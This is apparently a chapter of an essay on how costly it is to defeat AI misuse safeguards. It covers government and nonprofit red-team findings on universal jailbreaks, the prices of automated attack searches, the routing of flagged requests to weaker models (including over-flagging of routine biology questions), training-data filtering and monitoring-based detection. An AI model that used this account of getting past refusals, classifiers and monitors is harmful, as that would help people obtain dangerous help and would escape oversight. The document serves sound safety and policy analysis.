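The largest effect may be on people who never compare models. A student who opens whichever chatbot is already on his phone will get marked text from nearly any of them. He could install an open-weight model in an afternoon and lose nothing in quality, but he would have to know that the mark exists, care about it and set aside the time. For him, s is most of the obstacle, and a better open-weight model doesn't reduce it unless an app makes that model available with one tap.

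## Safeguards against dangerous requests

A student who switches to an unmarked open-weight model loses little, because it can still write an acceptable essay. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon, or with breaking into a hospital's network, may need the most capable model he can reach. Companies that run such models try to withhold that help by training the models to refuse, running classifiers (separate AI systems that check requests and answers), and watching for suspicious patterns of use. These safeguards don't show where content came from, but like watermarks they can fail, and testers have measured how hard they are to defeat.

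### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks AI companies' safeguards with the companies' cooperation. Its experts look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it is supposed to refuse. They have found one in every system they tested.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer prohibited questions about biology. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

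That difference may partly reflect what was already public. The expert found and used a known weakness in the first model but needed a new method for the second. If the first company had fixed the known weakness in time, its model might also have taken hours to defeat. Biology is also among the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, reports that defeating safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and 5 hours.

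More capable models weren't reliably harder to defeat. Scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute thinks the money and work a company puts into its defences matter much more.

The expert's hours are part of F, the fixed cost in the formula. At $100 an hour, seven hours cost $700, or 70 cents per person if 1,000 people share the result. Unlike the maker of a cracked game, a company that runs its own model can fix a weakness for everyone at once. An evader who publishes his method therefore spreads its cost over more people but also helps the company find it.

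### What expert hours say about everyone else

The institute expects a novice to take far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack, but it gives no figure. Multiplying the seven hours by ten or a hundred would be a guess, because a novice who doesn't understand how these systems work may never succeed. Novices may also succeed in minutes if an expert has published a method that still works, so the time an expert needs is a useful guide to novices only while no such method is circulating.

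The measure also goes no further than the model's answer, which the institute warns may be inaccurate, or useless to a novice who can't follow it. Still, in one of the institute's studies, non-experts who used AI models to plan a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with people who used only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), about 34% of the AI group would have. Carrying out a plan also takes materials and practice, although the institute found that novices with a model's help could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

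The hours also don't account for fear of punishment. A tester who works with the company's permission can fail as often as he likes, while a criminal risks losing his account or attracting the police. For the criminal, pS may be much larger than the value of seven hours.

### Later tests

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measured the dollar cost of evading such safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes an automated search for attacks that ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemistry or computer security.

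Breaking one model cost $58, and breaking another cost under $300. The other two, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal attack on them by the same method would cost more than $14,000, over 240 times the lowest price. These figures exclude the cost of developing FAR.AI's search tool, and an attacker would need one as good. But a skilled person could do better than the automated search. On some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal attacks about tenfold.

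The substitution ceiling applies here too, because someone for whom the $58 model is good enough has no reason to spend $14,000 defeating a rival's safeguards.

Anthropic reported that outside testers who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's computer-security safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. If successes came at random at a constant rate, this result would suggest, with 95% confidence, that each takes at least 330 hours on average. But testers aren't interchangeable, and a hundred people who each give up after ten hours may never reach the hard part. The AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

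Much of the search for jailbreaks is now automated. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1 an hour, that time would cost over $700,000, far more than most attackers could spend. But an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the company missed, and a search of the same scope may cost less in 2027.

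### Sending risky questions to a weaker model

Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, passes some flagged requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them, and notifies the user. This happens when a classifier flags a request about computer security, biology or chemistry, or flags suspected distillation, where somebody collects a model's answers to train a competing one.

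Answering flagged requests with a weaker model imposes a quality loss, q, on anyone the classifier catches, and reduces what an evader gains by getting past it. Suppose Fable 5's help with a task is worth $1,000 to an evader and Opus 4.8's help is worth $700. If the classifier blocked him completely, he would gain $1,000 by getting past it. Because he can get Opus 4.8's help without doing so, he gains only $300. This arrangement depends on the weaker model's help being safe to give, so Opus 4.8 needs its own safeguards.

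Honest users suffer the same quality loss. Silicon Canals reported that soon after the launch, routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer were going to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that it had set the classifiers cautiously to release the model sooner. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Flagging even 5% of sessions catches mostly harmless ones if very few are malicious. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are malicious and the classifiers flag 50,000, including all 100. In that case, 99.8% of the flagged sessions are harmless. A university couldn't accuse anybody with that error rate, but a company can reasonably give slightly worse answers in 49,900 harmless sessions. It can also let users verify their identity. Anthropic offers vetted security organisations a version of the same model, Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

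OpenAI made a similar trade-off. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful computer-security activity as those of earlier models, but users could retry blocked requests on a less capable model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, refuses a wider range of requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Liu and Camp's anti-spam scheme similarly gave harder puzzles to senders with bad records.

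Answers obtained past safeguards can also be less accurate than the model's usual ones. Defenders shouldn't rely on this, because the AI Security Institute's experts got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. A less skilled evader may get worse answers, and can't tell which ones are wrong if he doesn't know the subject.

### Knowledge left out of training

None of this protects a model that people can download, because they can switch off the classifiers and, according to the institute, basic techniques cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. Some models lack refusals for dangerous requests to begin with. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found that the safeguards on the open-weight model Kimi K3 didn't block offensive hacking requests at all.

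A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first filtered out documents related to biological threats, using a keyword search to flag suspicious ones. In one version, a classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents so that harmless ones could stay. The stricter version removed every flagged document, more than 8% of the total.

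The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subjects, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, whereas earlier protections, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within several hundred steps. Retraining on unrelated text, which undid one of the older protections, didn't restore the knowledge.

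That retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. At an assumed $4 per processor-hour, it cost $136. The filtering had used 80 processors for a day and a half, which comes to about $11,500 at the same price. The experiment therefore shows only that $136 worth of computing was not enough to restore the knowledge, not that restoring it costs an attacker more than removing it cost the developer. An attacker with a hundred times that budget might succeed if he could also find enough suitable text.

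Filtering still added less than 1% to the computing the developer needed for training. The share should be smaller for larger models, because the computing needed for filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model trained on it.

The filtered models could still use dangerous facts that someone gives them. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find those facts, a person could too, so the model may add little. Filtering protects most when the missing knowledge is scattered or hard for a novice to recognise.

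Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, tried something similar with hacking. As Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports, it removed cyberattack-related material from the model's training before releasing the weights. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the results were:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
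| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. An attacker who needed a success rate above 81% could use DeepSeek's model to recover about half of the lost performance without retraining anything.

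The cuts probably did so little for two reasons. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training, so whatever K3 had already learned about hacking was probably still there. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the text before their models had learned anything. Second, hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot was working hard to improve. A company can delete documents about biological viruses without making its model worse at writing software, but it can't as easily separate finding a flaw to fix it from finding one to exploit it.

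### When one success is enough

Stopping 90% of the people who write fake reviews prevents about 90% of the harm, if their reviews are equally misleading. Stopping 90% is far less adequate when the danger is a weapon that could kill a million people. Suppose 1,000 people want to build one, and each would have a 10% chance of succeeding with a model's help and none without it. If safeguards stopped 90% of them from getting that help, the remaining 100 would still build 10 such weapons on average.

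| Share stopped by safeguards | People left | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 100 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10 | 65% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 10% |

Stopping the first 900 people achieves practically nothing unless the last hundred are stopped too. Those hundred are probably the most skilled and determined, and the least likely to be deterred by a modest obstacle. They also need only one model that will help them, so the weakest safeguard on any sufficiently capable model matters more than the average safeguard. These numbers are invented, and real attackers might be far fewer or far less likely to succeed, but deterring most people would not be a sufficient defence against this kind of harm under any plausible numbers.

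The most serious objection to judging safeguards by how hard they are to defeat is that a single dangerous answer could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers reply that it takes more than one. OpenAI says that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that it has placed barriers along the whole chain, including automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across several conversations. Anthropic doubts that anyone can eliminate universal jailbreaks, and aims to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can detect and stop them before people use them at scale. It keeps records of all use of its most capable models for 30 days, partly to recognise attacks spread over many requests.

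Extra work can make detection much more likely. If each suspicious session has a 5% chance of leading to an investigation, someone who needs ten sessions has a 40% chance of being investigated, and someone who needs a hundred has a chance of over 99%. This assumes that each session's chance is independent of the others. If monitoring can't recognise the activity at all, extra sessions don't make detection more likely.

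Someone must then act before the harm occurs. Seven hours of extra work alone gives investigators very little time. But if the attacker still has three months of laboratory work ahead, even a warning that takes a week to reach the police is early enough. He may also have to buy equipment and materials, which gives suppliers a chance to notice him. Closing his account isn't enough, because he can try another company's model. FAR.AI describes this as a race in which the attacker gives up, attracts enough attention to get caught, or finds a model with safeguards weak enough that it helps him.

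The reply is weaker for computer attacks, where the remaining steps may take hours. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company can monitor and interrupt that work while it runs on its own servers. But when an attacker runs an open-weight model on his own machines, the developer can't see the work, close an account or recall the model. The reply also fails if a single answer gives the attacker the only thing he was missing.

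Delay also gives defenders time to prepare, even if no one is caught. The AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time when defenders know that a dangerous ability exists but criminals can't yet use it cheaply. OpenAI hopes that security teams will use GPT-5.6 to fix weaknesses during this time, because its tests suggested that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks.

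Safeguards give defenders time to prepare until an unguarded model has the same capabilities. The AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models in 2026 were four to seven months behind closed ones on computer security. That is long enough for a software company to fix a flaw and distribute the patch, but probably not for a hospital that has to replace its old machines.
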